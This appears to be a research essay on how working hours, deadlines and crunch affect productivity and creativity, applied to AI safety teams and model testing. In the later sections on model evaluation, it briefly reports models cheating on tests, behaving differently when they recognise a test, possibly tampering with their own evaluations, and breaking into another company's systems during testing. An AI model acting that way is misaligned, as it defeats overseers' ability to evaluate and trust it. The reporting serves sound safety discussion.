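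Collewet and Sauermann mention that longer hours could also raise output per hour, because getting started takes a fixed amount of time and people work better once they have warmed up. The women who cut shell forgings did get faster for the first several hours of a shift. If a researcher needs an hour and a half each day to get the whole problem back into her head, a three-hour day leaves her an hour and a half of real work, while a six-hour day leaves her four and a half, three times as much for twice the time.

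This second argument supports long sessions more than long weeks. With the same start-up time each day, a 40-hour week contains 34 useful hours if it is split into four days and 32.5 if it is split into five. A researcher who believes absorption matters could therefore protect whole days from interruption before she gives up her weekends.

Both arguments may be right about different parts of the day. If so, the value of extra hours depends largely on whether they make the good hours less productive. Suppose a researcher has four good hours on each of five days, or 20 a week, and adds ten tired hours, each a fifth as productive as a good one. The tired hours add as much output as two good hours, but if they also make her good hours 10% less productive, she gains nothing. The evidence on whether long hours reduce later productivity is divided. Pencavel found this effect from one week to the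 next among munition workers, while Collewet and Sauermann found no link between call agents' speed and their hours on previous days. But the agents spent only about 18 hours a week on calls, so they had plenty of time to recover.

None of these studies measured how often people found a better way to frame a problem. Studies of scientists' hours and publications, or of overtime in software and games, are closer to a safety team's work, but there too it is hard to tell whether the hours caused the results. For a safety team, the curve for munition workers probably applies best to work that can be divided into countable pieces, such as checking transcripts or running a planned series of experiments. A researcher who wants to work a fiftieth hour will probably lose least by spending it on that kind of task and leaving the unsolved problem for the morning.

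## How long researchers work and when their ideas come

For more than seventy years, researchers have compared scientists' working hours with the number of papers they publish, since papers are easier to count than insights. Depending on the study, the most productive scientists either spend only a few hours a day at their workplace or work longer than their colleagues. Almost all of this evidence is based on self-reported hours.

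### A much-quoted survey from 1951

For *Some Correlates of Technical and Scientific Productivity*, Van Zelst and Kerr (1951) sent a form to all 467 scientific and technical staff of the Illinois Institute of Technology and the Armour Research Foundation, and 194 replied. Respondents reported how many hours a week they spent on campus, how long they worked at home, and how many publications and inventions they had. Each person's score was their number of publications plus five times their number of inventions, because the group had about five times as many publications as inventions.

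People who spent about 10 to 20 hours a week at the workplace had the highest scores. Scores dipped among those who spent 24 to 35 hours there and rose slightly between 45 and 55. Van Zelst and Kerr suspected that the dip came from "pluggers", less capable staff who tried to look industrious by staying twice as long as they had to, but admitted they had no specific evidence about them. They thought the later rise came partly from physical research that ties people to bulky equipment.

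Popular writers have drawn stronger conclusions from this curve. According to Nautilus' *Darwin Was a Slacker and You Should Be Too* (2017), scientists who spent 25 hours a week at work were no more productive than those who spent five, and those who spent more than 60 were the least productive of all. The survey is too small for such exact comparisons. Dividing its 194 people into a dozen five-hour bands leaves about 16 in each. One person with twenty inventions would add 100 points to a band's total and raise its average by about 6, compared with an average score of 22 across the whole survey.

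The survey also compared people's current hours with their total career output. A professor who wrote forty papers during years of long weeks, and now works three mornings a week, would count as evidence for short hours. Van Zelst and Kerr report that the pattern held when they took age into account, but people of the same age may have changed their hours at different times.

Most importantly, these hours cover only time at the workplace. Van Zelst and Kerr warn that the high scorers probably did much of their creative work elsewhere. Scores were highest among people who worked about 3.5 hours a day at home, and Nautilus adds this to the 10 to 20 hours on campus to estimate a total of 25 to 38 hours a week. But scores also peaked among people with about 28 hours a week of fixed duties at a fixed place, such as lecturing or supervising a laboratory. Adding five days of work at home to those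 28 hours gives at least 45 hours. The survey can therefore support a short week or a fairly long one, depending on which peaks we add, and nothing shows that the people at one peak were also at the other.

Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews found a different curve in a larger American study from the 1960s. Scientists and engineers who averaged nine or ten hours a day tended to perform better than those who averaged eight or eleven. That would put the best week at 45 to 50 hours, though again the hours may not have caused the difference.

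### Europe's most productive academics

At first sight, the best recent evidence favours longer weeks. *The European research elite* (Kwiek, 2015) used surveys of 17,211 academics in 11 countries to identify roughly the top tenth of researchers in each country and field by the number of articles and book chapters published in three years. This group worked 6.2 hours a week more than other researchers on average. The difference was statistically significant in every country, ranging from 2.2 hours in Italy to 10.2 in Germany.

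The extra hours are far too few to explain the extra papers directly. In *The European research elite* (2025), a version of the study with fuller tables, British top performers report working 50.7 hours a week and other British researchers 43.4, a difference of 17%. Going by Kwiek's counts, the top performers published about 20 journal articles each in three years and the others 3.6. If output rose in proportion to hours, working 17% more would have brought the others only to 4.2. Part of the gap exists because Kwiek chose the top group for its output, but most of the difference still comes from something other than hours.

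Norway's top performers worked 40.9 hours a week, fewer than ordinary British researchers, but published about five times as many articles.

Kwiek then tested whether research hours predicted who belonged to the top group after controlling for other characteristics. They did in only three of the 11 countries (Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom), where each extra weekly hour of research raised the odds by 2.6% to 3.7%. For someone with a 10% chance of being in the top group, ten more weekly hours would correspond to a chance of about 13% or 14%. Being a professor more than tripled the odds in four countries, and working with colleagues abroad raised them substantially in five.

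There are several ways in which long hours and many papers could go together without one causing the other:

- Ambition. Kwiek describes the "sacred spark" theory, in which some scientists simply have much more drive and ability than others. Such people would stay late and publish a lot, but a less driven colleague who copied their hours would not get their results.
- Seniority and resources. A professor with ten students can put her name to papers that others mostly wrote, and Kwiek's data do not separate papers with one author from papers with many. On the other hand, researchers' views of whether funds were available did not predict membership of the top group in any country.
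- Success itself. Well-known researchers receive more requests to review papers, edit journals and sit on committees. In seven countries the top performers also spent longer on administration, so some of their long hours may be a result of publishing a lot.
- Freedom from other duties. In Ireland, Italy and Poland, the top performers spent less time teaching than their colleagues did.

The regressions may also understate the value of working long hours. If long hours helped someone become a professor, comparing her only with other professors removes part of the benefit of those hours. With only about a hundred top performers in most countries, Kwiek could also easily have missed a modest effect.

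Researchers' other duties deserve more attention in arguments about long working weeks. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (2022) analyses a survey in which American professors expected to work about 51 hours a week over the next five years, with only 20 hours for research, 7 for raising money, and 24 for teaching, administration and everything else. An employer who took over the fundraising could give these professors a third more research time without lengthening their week, whereas they would need a 58-hour week to gain the same time by working longer. These figures are forecasts rather than records, but they suggest that a safety team should count the hours its researchers spend on meetings and grant applications before asking them to work on Saturdays.

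### Manuscripts sent at night and at weekends

Computer records don't rely on people remembering their hours correctly. *Working 9 to 5, not the way to make an academic living* (Barnett, Mewburn and Schroter, 2019) examined when researchers submitted 49,464 manuscripts and 76,678 peer reviews to two medical journals, The BMJ and BMJ Open, between 2012 and 2019, with each time converted to the sender's local time.

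Researchers submitted 14% of manuscripts and 18% of reviews at the weekend, so a weekend day brought about two-fifths as many manuscripts as a weekday and just over half as many reviews. Barnett and his colleagues suggest that some researchers can't fit reviewing into their working day. They found no trend in weekend work over the seven years, although they had expected it to grow as pressure to publish increased.

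Where people lived made more difference to when they worked. Chinese researchers submitted 22% to 23% of their work at weekends, compared with 10% to 17% in the Scandinavian countries and Finland. In the hour after midnight, the number of manuscripts from China was 86% above the average. These differences were stable over time, which suggests that local custom strongly influences when people work.

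A timestamp records only the last step of the work, so someone who submits a paper on Sunday night may have written it in office hours or taken Wednesday off. Barnett and colleagues also did not have researchers' names, so they could not tell whether a few people worked every weekend or many did so occasionally, or whether the people who worked weekends produced better work. The records are good evidence that many researchers work outside office hours, but they do not show that doing so helps them.

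### Four hours a day

Many people claim that great thinkers worked only about four hours a day. If this were true of everyone, a safety team would gain little by asking people to think hard for longer.

The evidence on how long researchers work comes partly from biographies. Nautilus counts three ninety-minute periods of work in Charles Darwin's day, two in the morning and one in the late afternoon. Édouard Toulouse, a French psychiatrist who studied Henri Poincaré in the 1890s, reported that Poincaré did his hardest thinking from ten to noon and from five to seven. The mathematician G. H. Hardy worked from nine to one and thought that four hours of creative work a day was about the limit.

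The total depends on what we count as work. Darwin spent part of each day answering letters, many of them about his research, and read a scientific book in the evening. Brain Pickings' *Darwin's Daily Routine* (2013) adds that he often lay awake for hours thinking about a problem he had failed to solve that day. He was also ill for much of his life and recorded the time he lost to it, so illness may have forced him to stop at noon. Poincaré was a professor and a mining official as well as a mathematician. The novelist Anthony Trollope, another of the examples, wrote for under three hours each morning, then worked a full day at the post office.

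It is easy to find famous people who worked short days, and just as easy to find ones who worked long days. Isaac Newton's assistant recalled that Newton seldom went to bed before two or three in the morning and often forgot to eat. The mathematician Paul Erdős was known for working nineteen-hour days with the help of stimulants. A Victorian scientist who ran a business described working on science until two, three or four in the morning and starting business again at nine. Poincaré himself made his first advance on the Fuchsian functions during a sleepless night. These cases show that four hours isn't a limit for everyone, though they don't show that long days are better.

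The other source is a 1993 study of violin students in Berlin by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. They compared ten students whom teachers considered potential soloists, ten good students from the same department and ten future music teachers. According to their diaries, students in the two stronger groups practised alone for about 24 hours a week, or three and a half hours a day, in sessions of about 80 minutes. The future teachers practised for about nine hours a week. The stronger groups also slept more, 8.6 hours a day including naps, compared with 7.8 for the future teachers.

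The three groups of students averaged about 51 hours a week on music, including lessons, rehearsals and performances, which is about as long as the American professors expected to work. The best students practised and slept as long as the good ones, so the diaries can't explain why the best were better. Ericsson and his colleagues attributed the difference to practice over many years.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the study with 39 students in Cleveland, 13 in each group. They registered their predictions and analyses in advance, and the interviewers did not know which group each student belonged to. Ericsson's team had reported neither precaution. The table gives the students' average estimates of how many hours they had practised alone by age 18.

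| Group | Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland the best students had practised no more than the good ones, and the difference between the two groups was well within the range of chance. The best students also estimated that they now practised less, 22.7 hours a week compared with 30.7 for the good ones. Both groups had practised more than the third, so practice plainly matters, but the samples are too small to show that the best students benefited from practising less.

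The good students' estimate was 4.4 hours a day, and one of them reported 45.5 hours a week, or 6.5 a day. Both figures are above the four-hour limit, but people overestimate their hours. The stronger students in Berlin estimated 29.8 hours for a typical week but recorded 24.3 in their diaries, an overestimate of 23%. Macnamara and Maitra also found significant overestimates. If the good students in Cleveland overestimated by as much as those in Berlin, they practised for about 25 hours a week, which is again about three and a half hours a day. A 23% error would also be larger than the 17% gap between Britain's top researchers and the rest, although it would distort that comparison only if one group overestimated more than the other.

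So four hours may describe how long many musicians practise, but not how long anyone can think. Nobody assigned the students to practise for four hours or for seven. In support of a limit, Ericsson and his colleagues cited older studies of skills such as typing, in which learners gained essentially nothing from practising more than four hours a day. They also mentioned contrary experiments in which people did mental multiplication for twelve hours a day, several days in a row, without a clear decline in performance. The participants came to dislike the work so much that it would have been hard to continue beyond four days. People may therefore stop hard mental work because it becomes unpleasant, well before they become unable to do it.

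Violin practice also differs from research in ways that could raise or lower the limit. A violinist repeats a difficult passage, listens for mistakes and knows what it should sound like. A researcher can switch between reading, calculating and talking to colleagues, which may let her work for longer, but she has no teacher to tell her that she is working on the wrong problem. The evidence supports protecting a few hours for her hardest work, but it gives her little reason to stop after four hours if the work is going well.

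### When physicists and writers have their ideas

Researchers who think hard for only part of the day may have some of their ideas during the rest of it. *When the Muses Strike* (Gable, Hopper and Schooler, 2019) asked people to write down their ideas on the day they had them. Its first study followed 45 physicists and 53 professional writers for two weeks, and its second followed 27 physicists and 60 writers for one week.

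Each night, participants described their most important creative idea of the day, if they had one. They reported what they had been doing and thinking about when it came, whether they had been stuck on the problem, and whether the idea felt like an "aha" moment. They also rated its importance and creativity from 1 to 7. The researchers sent participants their descriptions six months later in the first study and three months later in the second, and asked them to rate the ideas again.

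About 28% of the ideas in each study came while people were doing something unrelated to work, such as paying a bill. Under a stricter definition of mind wandering, which also required that the person had been thinking about something else, the share was 19.9% in the first study and 19.2% in the second.

The researchers say that roughly 20% holds for both professions, but their own tables show a lower share for the physicists in the second study. Only 12.3% of those physicists' ideas came while they were doing something unrelated to work, so the share under the stricter definition can't be higher than that. In the first study, the physicists' share was at most 18.8%. Writers had about a third of their ideas away from work in both studies. Theoretical physics is closer to alignment research than screenwriting is, so 12% to 19% is a better guide for a safety team than 20%, and even that range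 may be too high because both numbers are upper limits.

People rated their ideas from mind wandering about as highly as their other ideas. In ratings made the same night, ideas from mind wandering averaged 0.12 points lower for importance in the first study and 0.07 points lower in the second, and the differences in creativity were smaller still. The confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about 0.4 points in either direction. Months later, people rated their ideas as slightly more creative and less important than they had at first, and this change did not differ significantly between ideas from mind wandering and the others. But people were judging their own ideas, and a few months may be too short to tell whether an idea in physics was important.

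The feeling of "aha" was a poor guide to how important people would later judge an idea. In the first study, people rated ideas that came with this feeling 0.97 points more important than their other ideas on the night they had them, but those ratings later fell by 0.75 points more than the ratings of other ideas. In the second study, the initial advantage was 0.68 points and the extra fall was 0.77, so the advantage disappeared. A team excited by a sudden idea would do well to look at it again later, before reorganizing its work.

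For their most interesting result, the researchers compared where ideas came from when people had been stuck on a problem and when they had been making steady progress. They left out ideas about new problems.

| Share of ideas that came during mind wandering | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| At an impasse | 26.2% | 19.7% |
| Making steady progress | 13.9% | 9.2% |

In both studies, the odds that an idea came during mind wandering were a little over twice as high for people who had been stuck. This link remained when the researchers accounted for "aha" feelings, which matters because a surprising idea might make people think afterwards that they had been stuck. The result fits the view that leaving a problem helps people escape a wrong approach, but laboratory tests have given little reliable evidence that mind wandering is the cause.

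A simpler explanation, however, is that people who are stuck on a problem often put it aside and spend less time on it, so a larger share of their ideas about it would come at other times even if mind wandering didn't help. Even when people were stuck, about three-quarters of their ideas in the first study and four-fifths in the second came while they were working or thinking about the problem.

To find out whether ideas come faster away from work, we would need to know how long people spent there. Suppose a share s of a person's ideas come during mind wandering away from work, and she spends a share f of her waking time in that state. The rate of ideas in that state, compared with the rate during the rest of her day, is

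(s / f) ÷ ((1 − s) / (1 − f))

If 20% of a researcher's ideas come while she is neither working nor thinking about the problem, and she spends half her waking day that way, then ideas come four times as fast when she is on task. The two rates are equal only if she spends 20% of her waking day off task, which is a little over three hours out of sixteen. Most people have more free time than that, but they may spend some of it thinking about work, and ideas from those moments counted as on task in the study.

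Gable and colleagues acknowledge that so many ideas may have come outside work because people weren't working for much of the time. They asked participants each night how long they had worked and slept, but did not analyse the answers in this article. Those answers could help to establish how many ideas people had per hour at work and per hour outside it.

Even with an exact rate, a researcher would not know whether to go home earlier. An idea that comes to her while she is cooking may depend on the six hours she spent on the problem that day, and might never have come after only three. It might also have come at her desk an hour later if she had stayed. It would be more useful to compare the same person's longer and shorter working days, counting every idea she has before the following evening, wherever she has it.

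## Deadlines, time pressure and crunch

People often work their longest weeks just before a deadline. The deadline may help by giving them a reason to drop everything less important, or it may lead them to skip checks and settle for the first idea that seems to work. It can also make them sleep less, which harms their attention in ways they may not notice.

A safety team with a model evaluation due in two weeks could agree on a sprint, a planned period of intensive work with a fixed end. It could instead keep its normal hours and protect people's focus by cancelling their other duties. Or it could fall into crunch, which is sustained overtime forced by the deadline. Crunch becomes open-ended if each missed deadline is replaced by a new one.

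Suppose the evaluation is due in two weeks and needs 60 hours from each tester. If meetings and other duties take up 15 hours of a tester's 40-hour week, she has only 50 hours for the evaluation and is ten hours short. She can meet the deadline by working five hours of overtime a week, which lengthens her week to 45 hours, or by skipping five hours of meetings a week, which keeps it at 40.

Time pressure is therefore different from long hours. A tester with 45 hours of work to fit into a 35-hour week will feel rushed, while a researcher absorbed in a problem may work 60 hours without feeling rushed.

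### Creative thinking under time pressure

The best-known study of how deadlines affect ideas is *Creativity Under the Gun* (2002), by the psychologist Teresa Amabile with Constance Hadley and Steven Kramer. They collected more than 9,000 daily diary entries from 177 employees in 22 project teams at seven American companies. In each entry, employees rated the time pressure they felt on a seven-point scale and described an event from that day's work. The researchers searched these descriptions for evidence of creative thinking, such as a new idea.

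On days when people rated their time pressure 7, the top of the scale, they were 45% less likely to think creatively than on other days. They also thought less creatively for the next two days. One possible reason is that people under pressure have no time to set a problem aside and come back to it.

The employees felt more creative on high-pressure days, although their descriptions contained less evidence of creativity. Similarly, people in the two-week sleep experiment felt only slightly sleepy when their attention was at its worst. A team that feels inspired during a crunch should check what it has produced before trusting that feeling.

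Nobody assigned the deadlines at random, so the pressure may not have caused all of the difference. For example, a day full of small chores feels rushed and also includes little work that requires new ideas.

The study's most useful finding is that people did think creatively on some high-pressure days. On those days they could usually spend much of their time on one activity without interruption, and they believed that the work was important and the urgency was real. On the more common kind of high-pressure day, they had many meetings and last-minute changes of plan, and felt they were rushing without making progress.

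This suggests that a team with a real deadline should protect people's focus, for example by cancelling meetings, before it extends their hours. But the exception was rare, and it may partly describe days when the work was already going well. A manager also can't make people believe in a deadline that she invented to hurry them.

Other research suggests that moderate time pressure may be better for creativity than very little or a great deal. Baer and Oldham (2006) collected data from 170 employees of a manufacturing company and 10 supervisors. Creativity was highest at intermediate levels of time pressure, but only among employees who scored high on both openness to experience (a personality trait) and support for creativity from their supervisors and coworkers. If half the employees scored high on each and the two were unrelated, only about 43 people would fit that description, which is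 a small group from which to estimate a curve. The study also doesn't show how many days a manager should allow for a task.

The effect may also depend on the kind of idea. In later research on 203 employees and their supervisors, time pressure reduced radical creativity, apparently because people spent less time looking for ideas outside their own work. Moderate pressure was best for incremental creativity, which improves on what already exists. Finding a new framing for a research problem is closer to radical creativity, so a deadline that helps someone improve a known test could hinder a colleague who needs a different idea of what to test.

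Time pressure can also both help and harm the same person. *Dual Influencing Paths of Time Pressure on Employee Creativity* (Yu and Wang, 2022) studied 342 employee-supervisor pairs at three points in time. It linked time pressure to lower creativity through burnout, and to higher creativity through job crafting (changing one's own tasks and ways of working).

Researchers estimate each such path by multiplying its two links. If one more point of pressure goes with 0.3 more points of burnout, and each point of burnout goes with 0.4 fewer points of creativity, the path contributes 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. A path through job crafting that contributed +0.12 would cancel it, and a study would show no total effect. This may be one reason earlier studies of time pressure and creativity have conflicting results. It also suggests pressure does less harm to people who are free to change how they work,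 for example by dropping a test that no longer seems useful.

### Faster software and more faults

Software developers also work under tight deadlines, and their output is easier to count. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (2019) reviewed 102 papers and found that most of the high-quality studies reported higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. This is what we would expect if developers write code faster by checking it less.

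Whether a team gains from this depends on how much time the faults take to repair. Suppose a developer normally makes ten changes a week, one of them faulty, and repairing a faulty change takes as long as making two new ones. After repairs, she has the equivalent of eight changes. If pressure raises her output to twelve changes but three are faulty, she is left with the equivalent of six. She makes a fifth more changes under the deadline, but after repairs she has a quarter less than in a normal week. If only one of the twelve were faulty, she would be left with the equivalent of ten, and the pressure would have been worthwhile.

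An earlier review, *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017), lists conditions that may change these effects. Pressure seems to cause more errors in complex tasks than in simple ones, and to affect experienced workers less. Giving people more control over their work, or putting them in a capable, supportive team, seems to help. The review presents these as hypotheses for software, because some of the evidence comes from other professions.

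Company records suggest that a little budget pressure can save time and too much can waste it. Nan and Harter (2009), in *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort*, analysed projects at a large technology firm and measured budget pressure by how far the agreed budget fell below the team's estimate. As this pressure increased, projects at first took less time and effort, then more. The researchers expected the same curve for schedule pressure but did not find it. Neither measure counts overtime, so the study doesn't show how many extra hours are too many.

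Records of code changes offer more direct evidence about working late. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam (2011), in *Do Time of Day and Developer Experience Affect Commit Bugginess?*, examined two large open-source projects, the Linux kernel and the PostgreSQL database. Changes submitted between midnight and 4 a.m. were more likely to contain bugs, and those submitted between 7 a.m. and noon were less likely to. Tiredness could explain this, but so could unusually hard problems that keep developers up late. Developers who always work at night may also be well rested at those hours.

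The evidence on video games consists largely of what developers say about their own projects. The most famous account of crunch is a 2004 blog post, published anonymously by Erin Hoffman, whose partner worked at Electronic Arts. She wrote that managers first asked for eight-hour days six days a week, supposedly to avoid a worse crunch later. They then asked for twelve-hour days, and finally for seven days a week, about 85 hours a week. By her account, they kept announcing end dates that passed without relief, although the project was on schedule throughout. This is one person's complaint about one team, but it describes how temporary overtime can become open-ended.

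The Game Outcomes Project, led by the developer Paul Tozour, surveyed a few hundred game developers and published its results in 2014 and 2015. Projects with more crunch tended to turn out worse. Since teams often crunch because a project is already in trouble, this doesn't show that crunch caused the worse results. Developers may also remember long hours more vividly when the game failed. Still, Tozour found no sign that crunch rescued troubled games, and we might expect a survey like this to show some if it regularly did.

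Evidence from software development applies best to the part of safety work that involves writing and running code. The same rise in errors does far more harm in testing for dangerous capabilities before a release, because a team can usually fix a faulty script the following week but can't do that with a capability its testers missed.

### Shifts at Bletchley Park

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre in the Second World War, did urgent work that included some very hard conceptual problems. Many of its staff worked shorter hours than people imply when they cite the war, as they often do, to defend long hours for urgent research.

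They worked six days a week in eight-hour shifts, which started at eight in the morning, four in the afternoon and midnight. That is 48 hours a week, just below the 49 at which munition workers' output had begun to slow down in the previous war. Staff changed shifts every week. At the end of each three-week cycle they went off duty at eight in the morning and returned at four that afternoon, so they worked sixteen hours out of twenty-four. They had a week's leave four times a year, but the work was tedious and required intense concentration, and some of the young women who did much of it collapsed and needed long rests.

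Bletchley covered its desks around the clock by recruiting more people instead of relying on longer hours, and by 1945 it had almost 10,000 people. Covering one desk takes 168 hours a week, which requires three and a half people working 48 hours each, or two working 84.

In October 1941 four senior codebreakers at Bletchley Park, including the mathematician Alan Turing, wrote directly to Winston Churchill. They explained that the punched-card section had stopped working night shifts because it had too few staff and those it had were overworked. This delayed finding the German navy's daily cipher settings by at least twelve hours. They asked for about twenty more clerks rather than longer hours from the existing staff, and Churchill ordered his officials to give the codebreakers what they needed.

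Bletchley's success therefore doesn't show that long weeks produce breakthroughs, or that 48 hours was the right number. Polish mathematicians had given the British their methods for attacking the Enigma cipher machine just before the war. German operators made mistakes, British sailors captured documents, and engineers built machines that tested possible settings far faster than people could. Turing worked out how the German navy set up its messages at the end of 1939, but his colleagues could not read them regularly until they obtained captured material in 1941. No similar centre with the same advantages worked different hours, so there is nothing to compare Bletchley with.

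The shifts also suited the work, because messages arrived all day and night, the Germans changed their settings daily, and information about a submarine's position soon became useless. An AI safety team that monitors a running system has a similar reason to work in shifts, but that reason doesn't apply to a researcher whose problem won't change overnight, such as how to define honesty.

### Working hours at AI companies

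Journalists Olson and Bobrowsky (2025) interviewed staff at leading AI companies and report, in *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race*, that top researchers and executives at the biggest laboratories regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Several compared their situation to war. The article also describes Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic who no longer has time for social media and instead follows his colleagues' theories and experiments on the company's messaging system.

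A week has 168 hours. If someone works 100 of them and sleeps the 8.16 hours a night that the sleep researchers estimated people need, she has about 11 hours left for meals, travel, family and everything else, or about an hour and a half a day. If she works 80 hours, she has about 31 left. So a person who really works 100 hours a week almost certainly cuts her sleep, and lack of sleep would then account for much of the apparent effect of long hours.

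However, these figures are anecdotes, and people overestimate their hours. If AI researchers overestimated by 23%, as the stronger violin students in Berlin did, a reported 100 hours would be about 81 and a reported 80 about 65. It is also unclear whether people count reading the company's messages in bed as work. The interviews concern a core group of researchers and executives, who may work much longer weeks than their colleagues.

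In an early 2025 memo, Google cofounder Sergey Brin told staff in the company's AI unit that "60 hours a week is the sweet spot of productivity", according to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry. He also warned that people who work a lot more than that can burn out or lose creativity. He offered this as his own experience and gave no data.

Sixty hours is close to the peak that Pencavel estimated for munition workers if "sweet spot" means the greatest total output, but well past the sweet spot if it means the greatest output per hour. A company that pays a fixed salary may care more about total output, while its staff may reasonably prefer the free time. Pencavel's curve is for people making shell parts, so it is weak support for a rule about AI research.

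The Pragmatic Engineer also collects examples from other companies. An engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, described his team as "grinding in the office day and night", and the head of the software company Replit posted photographs of his staff working at midnight. People post such pictures because the night was unusual or because they want to impress investors and recruits, and they rarely post pictures of offices that are empty by six.

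Some smaller companies have made long hours a condition of the job. Nolan (2025), in *Some Silicon Valley AI startups are asking employees...*, describes the "996" schedule, which runs from nine in the morning to nine at night, six days a week, for a total of 72 hours including breaks. These startups may not resemble the large laboratories where most frontier models come from.

Wired reported in June 2025 that OpenAI would largely shut down for a week so that staff, many of whom had been working 80-hour weeks, could recharge. Executives planned to keep working and worried that Meta, which was recruiting OpenAI's researchers, would use the week to approach more of them. A shared week off has an advantage over individual holidays because no colleagues are sending messages. But it reduces average working hours very little. Someone who works 80 hours a week for 25 weeks and then takes one week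 off still averages about 77 hours a week.

None of these accounts gives the average weekly working hours at any leading company, for safety staff or anyone else. A company could measure this fairly easily by asking a random sample of employees to keep a diary of their hours for two weeks. Until one publishes the results, these reports are good evidence that some people work extremely long hours, but poor evidence of how many do.

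### Days instead of months to test a model

Release dates put particular pressure on the people who test models for dangerous abilities. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had greatly shortened the time it allowed for these tests. According to TechBriefly's (2025) summary of the report, testers had six months to review GPT-4 and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. For a newer model, o3, they expected to have less than a week. One tester called the change "reckless". The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* attributes the change to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Both articles rely on the Financial Times report, so they don't confirm each other.

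OpenAI rejected the criticism. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That could well be true of routine tests, which a computer can run thousands of times in an afternoon, but it is less convincing for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, like those that took two months to discover in GPT-4.

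METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reports that it received access to an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 than the public did, one week before the model's release. If testers find a serious problem at that stage, the company has only days to understand it, fix it and retest the model.

Overtime can't make up for a reduction of this size. Six months of 40-hour weeks give each tester about 1,040 hours. A single 80-hour week gives her less than 8% of that, and the whole week has only 168 hours. Unless the company adds testers or automates some of the work, it has to test less or move the release.

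Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers were still getting days instead of weeks. Outside testers often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, and once they reach it, they can't run more tests however late they stay. Larger tests also need more computing power, and each result takes longer to interpret because models increasingly cheat or recognize that they are being tested.

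Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that the short testing periods and limited access arise because companies give outsiders access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, testers may find it hard to insist on another week, and working through the weekend may be their only option. The article does not include a reply from the companies about the time they allow.

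Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published with the model, has a section on the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. In it, Anthropic reports that staff used the model to debug the software for its own evaluations, and acknowledges that a model with bad aims could in principle interfere with the tests meant to detect those aims. Tired or hurried staff would be less likely to notice such interference, so automation that saves time can also remove a check.

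Similar concerns came up with a later model, Opus 4.7. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, review a nearly final draft of its alignment assessment. The review said the assessment was put together under time pressure, left open some questions about whether the model behaved differently when it recognized a test, and had less evidence from use inside the company than some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed. The disclosure is unusually frank, but the company released the model anyway, and readers can't tell what a few more weeks would have revealed.

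Some evaluators would rather test throughout training than concentrate testing just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during safety testing, which supports his point. Testing throughout training would also spread the work over months, so a single date would matter less. But testers could face a permanent crunch if a company trains models continuously and doesn't hire enough of them.

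### When AI tools fill the saved time

AI tools could relieve some of this pressure by doing part of the work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI productivity paradox*, describes tasks that used to take six hours and now take less than one. He also reports executives saying that companies use the saved time to demand more output from the same people. If a six-hour task takes one hour, an employee can finish five hours earlier or do six tasks in the same time. If she does six, she has to understand six problems and check six results instead of one.

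The most detailed evidence comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. With AI tools, employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Some wrote prompts at lunch, or sent one last prompt before leaving their desks so that the AI could work while they were away.

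In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school, the researchers said that employees talked about momentum and new abilities while they were prompting and experimenting, but that some of them felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so growth or competition might have made its employees busier anyway. But the researchers watched the work over months, which makes this better evidence than a single survey.

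Other evidence is consistent with this, though none is conclusive. Gizmodo's *Amazon Employees Say AI Is Just Increasing Workload* reports similar complaints at a much larger company. In American time diaries from 2004 to 2023, greater exposure to AI in an occupation is associated with longer working hours and less leisure. But people in those occupations may differ in other ways, and the diaries end before AI agents became common.

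One person can supervise several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. Fortune (2026) mentions a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 1,500 American workers, in which 14% of those who used AI reported mental fatigue from using or supervising too much of it. People reported higher productivity when they went from one tool to two or three, but lower productivity beyond that. These are self-ratings at one point in time. People who are already overloaded might turn to more tools, so the number of tools may not have caused the fatigue.

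A simple calculation shows why supervision can fill a day. If an agent works alone for a minutes and then needs r minutes of a person's attention, the number of agents she can keep busy is

n = (a + r) / r

If each agent works alone for 30 minutes and a researcher takes 6 minutes to check its result, she can keep six agents busy. But she then has to check results all day without a break and remember what each agent was doing. If one confusing result takes her half an hour to check, the other five agents finish and wait. She will be tempted to approve the next few results without reading them properly.

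The amount of work to check is growing quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work (Fortune, 2026). If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a researcher would spend about two and a half hours of an eight-hour day checking three days of output. If it takes a quarter as long, she would spend six hours and have two left for her own thinking.

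Switching among agents differs from the alternation between tasks that helped people in the creativity experiments. Participants worked on two problems themselves, whereas a researcher with six agents mostly judges the agents' work in short bursts and may never spend long enough on one problem to prepare it properly. She also now reviews another agent's results during the gaps when she used to wait for code to run and might have set a problem aside.

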